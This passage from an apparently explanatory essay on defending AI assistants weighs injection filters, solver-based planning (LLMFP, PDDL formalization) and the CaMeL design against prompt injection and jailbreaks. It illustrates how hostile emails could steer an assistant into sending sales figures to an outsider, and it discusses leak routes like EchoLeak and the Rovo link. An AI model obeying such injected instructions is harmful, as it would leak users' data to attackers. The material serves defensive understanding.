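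Sadrieh's experiments measured accuracy and variation on classification and short-answer tasks. They included no jailbreaks or injections, so we can't tell from them whether steadier models are safer. A steady model can also be consistently wrong. In one example from the thesis, a model trained with Prompt-TIES gave the same wrong answer to every phrasing of a question about cause and effect.

### Filters and known attacks

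A filter that looks for hostile text can also be sensitive to wording, as it was in EchoLeak and in the tests by Louck and colleagues. Adding a filter to a model can therefore replace one sensitivity to wording with another, although an attacker then has to find text that gets past both the filter and the model.

Making the filter stricter would catch more rewordings, but it would also block more harmless emails. Suppose one email in 10,000 is hostile, and a filter catches 90% of hostile emails and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million emails, it would catch 90 hostile ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Maria would soon learn to ignore its warnings, or her employer would loosen the filter.

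Filters still reduce the number of successful attacks, but Anthropic's probes made little difference against the stronger version of Shade once it had 200 attempts at each scenario. A filter like this helps much more against someone who sends one email than against someone who can keep trying.

Training a model on known attacks has a related limit, because a large collection of attacks isn't necessarily varied. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 hostile emails, but 9,000 are light edits of the same ten. Most of the training would then cover only ten ideas, and the model might learn to recognise their phrasing instead of checking whether the sender has the right to give instructions. A test set drawn from the same collection would hide the problem because it would contain the same ten ideas. Developers can reduce the risk by removing near-copies and testing the model on whole families of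 attacks that were left out of training.

### Leaving the planning to a solver

Models that plan badly when familiar names disappear may still describe the problem correctly. A separate program, called a solver, can then search for a plan using only the rules, so the names don't affect the search.

*Planning Anything with Rigor* (Hao, Zhang and Fan, 2024) describes LLMFP, a system that works this way. It uses a solver, rather than PDDL, to look for values that satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic conditions.

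1. The model identifies the goal, the decisions to make and the constraints.
2. It lists every variable the program will need, with its type, its source and any conditions on it.
3. It writes code that states the problem for the solver.
4. The solver runs, and the model turns the result into a readable plan.
5. The model checks each step, corrects the first one that looks wrong and continues from there, up to five times.

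For puzzles like Blocksworld, which state every rule, the system skips the first step. The table gives the percentage of 602 problems for which each method found a shortest possible plan.

| Method | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 41.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o with LLMFP | 96.2 | 77.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 43.2 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with LLMFP | 93.0 | 98.0 |
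| o1-preview alone | 88.4 | 31.9 |

With the solver, Claude did slightly better on the misleading names than on the ordinary ones. GPT-4o still scored almost 19 points lower on the misleading names. Names don't affect the solver, so that drop must come from the model's part of the work. Without the list of variables in step 2, GPT-4o solved almost none of the Blocksworld or Mystery problems.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to write PDDL problem files for a conventional planner. If the planner rejects a file or finds no plan, the model gets a description of the fault and up to five attempts to repair it. Together, the model and planner solved 87.3% of 600 Mystery Blocksworld problems. Of the models tested without a planner, GLM-5 did best, solving 82.0%, while Claude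 4.6 solved 60.5% and GPT-5.2 solved 6.2%.

Most of the improvement came from training. On the researchers' own set of problems, training raised the share of readable files that the planner could solve from 9.7% to 80.1%, and the repairs then raised it to 80.7%.

This measure counts any file for which the planner finds a plan, even if the file describes the wrong problem. Jiang and colleagues also report how often the plan agreed with a reference plan, but for the trained Llama model that rate is higher than the rate of finding any plan, which their definitions don't allow. The 87.3% is therefore less certain than a success rate from a program that checks plans against the original puzzle.

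The study also doesn't show how the system copes with everyday rewording, because the researchers produced their descriptions from fixed templates and deliberately avoided free paraphrase. The case for a solver is also weaker for the strongest models than it was in 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working alone, nearly matched the best conventional planner on Corrêa and colleagues' renamed tasks.

### A perfect plan for the wrong goal

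A solver guarantees at most that the plan fits the description it was given. In some tests on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, the code written by LLMFP stated which squares were next to each other but not that all other squares weren't. The solver therefore treated distant squares as neighbours, which made the plan shorter. Hao and colleagues describe a similar danger in a coffee supply problem. If the model does not rule out negative quantities, the cheapest plan can involve shipping a negative amount of coffee.

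A solver wouldn't correct a misreading of Maria's deadline either. If the assistant translates it as a rule that the meeting must start by noon, the solver may well book twelve o'clock. The chance of a correct result is

P(correct) = P(description is right) × P(plan is valid, if the description is right).

A perfect solver raises the second factor to 1. If Maria's wording gives the assistant a 90% chance of describing her request correctly, the booking can't be right more than about 90% of the time, except by luck.

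The solver handles a hostile goal the same way as a legitimate one. If the model reads the outsider's email before it writes the description, and includes "the sales figures are at the outside address" among the goals, the solver will find an efficient way to achieve that, and every step of the plan will be valid.

Formal rules can help with security if someone other than the model writes them. The company could specify in advance that a file can be sent only to someone with permission to see it. The solver would then find no plan for the theft, whatever goal the email added to the description. But this works only if the model can't change the rule and the permissions come from the company's records, not from the email.

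### Fixing the plan before reading the email

An agent is much harder to hijack if it decides what to do before it reads anything an outsider could have written. Willison proposed in 2023 that a model with tools should never see untrusted text, and that a second model without tools should read it instead. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, develops this idea into a system called CaMeL.

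Suppose Maria writes, "Send Tom the file he asked for in his last email." CaMeL would handle it roughly as follows:

1. The first model sees only Maria's request and a list of tools. It writes a short program that finds Tom's last email, extracts the name of the file, fetches the file and sends it to Tom.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs something from the email, the interpreter gives the text to the second model, which has no tools. That model returns a value of a set type, such as a file name. The first model never sees it.
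4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from a labelled value inherits the label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy written in code. For instance, the policy might allow a file to go only to people who already have access to it. If the call breaks the policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks Maria.

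If an outsider sends an email asking for the sales figures, the request can't add a step, because the program already exists. Hostile text could still cause the second model to return "sales figures" as the file name or an outsider's address as Tom's. The labels and the policy are meant to catch this. The label on the address shows that it came from an outsider's email, and the outsider has no permission to read the file.

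The system guarantees that untrusted text can't change which actions the program contains, and that data can't go where the policy forbids. This guarantee depends on the interpreter and the policy being correct, but it doesn't require either model to recognise an attack, so rewording the email doesn't help an attacker send data to a forbidden recipient. This is the clearest case of a defence that limits data theft without making the models less sensitive to wording.

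The protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. CaMeL also needs more computation, and somebody has to write and maintain the policies. If a policy is too strict, Maria will get so many approval requests that she approves them all without reading them.

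Some tasks don't fit CaMeL's design well, because the first model has to plan without seeing the data. It can't turn "Do what Tom asks in his email" into a fixed program without knowing what the email says, and it can't use the email to work out what Maria meant by an unclear request. CaMeL may therefore depend more on the wording of the user's request than an ordinary agent does, though this is a guess.

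Other attacks can still work without breaking the policy. Hostile text can make the second model write a false summary, which Maria then reads and believes. A product page that falsely claims the cheaper item is sold out can still influence a purchase. Information can also leak through the program's behavior. If the program loads an outside page once for each unpaid invoice, the page's owner can count the visits to learn how many invoices are unpaid.

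Simpler limits give part of the same protection. One of Willison's three conditions for theft is a way to send data out, which a company can restrict by stopping an assistant from contacting unapproved addresses or loading images from the web. These limits also work regardless of the attacker's wording, but they fail if the list of approved sites is flawed, as it was in EchoLeak.

CaMeL treats the user's request as trustworthy, so it offers little protection when that assumption is wrong. The hostile link that Varonis found put the attacker's words into Rovo as though the user had typed them, and CaMeL's first model would have written a program to carry them out. A jailbreak comes from the user, so CaMeL treats it as trustworthy too. If Maria asks for Tom's private appointments, the fixed plan will include opening his calendar.

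Ordinary access control protects against both jailbreaks and injections, but only for data the user isn't entitled to see. If the calendar software blocks Maria's account from seeing Tom's private appointments, she can't get them through her assistant by rewording her request, and neither can a stranger by sending an email. Access control can't protect the sales figures, which Maria needs for her work, or stop a model from explaining something dangerous that it learned in training.
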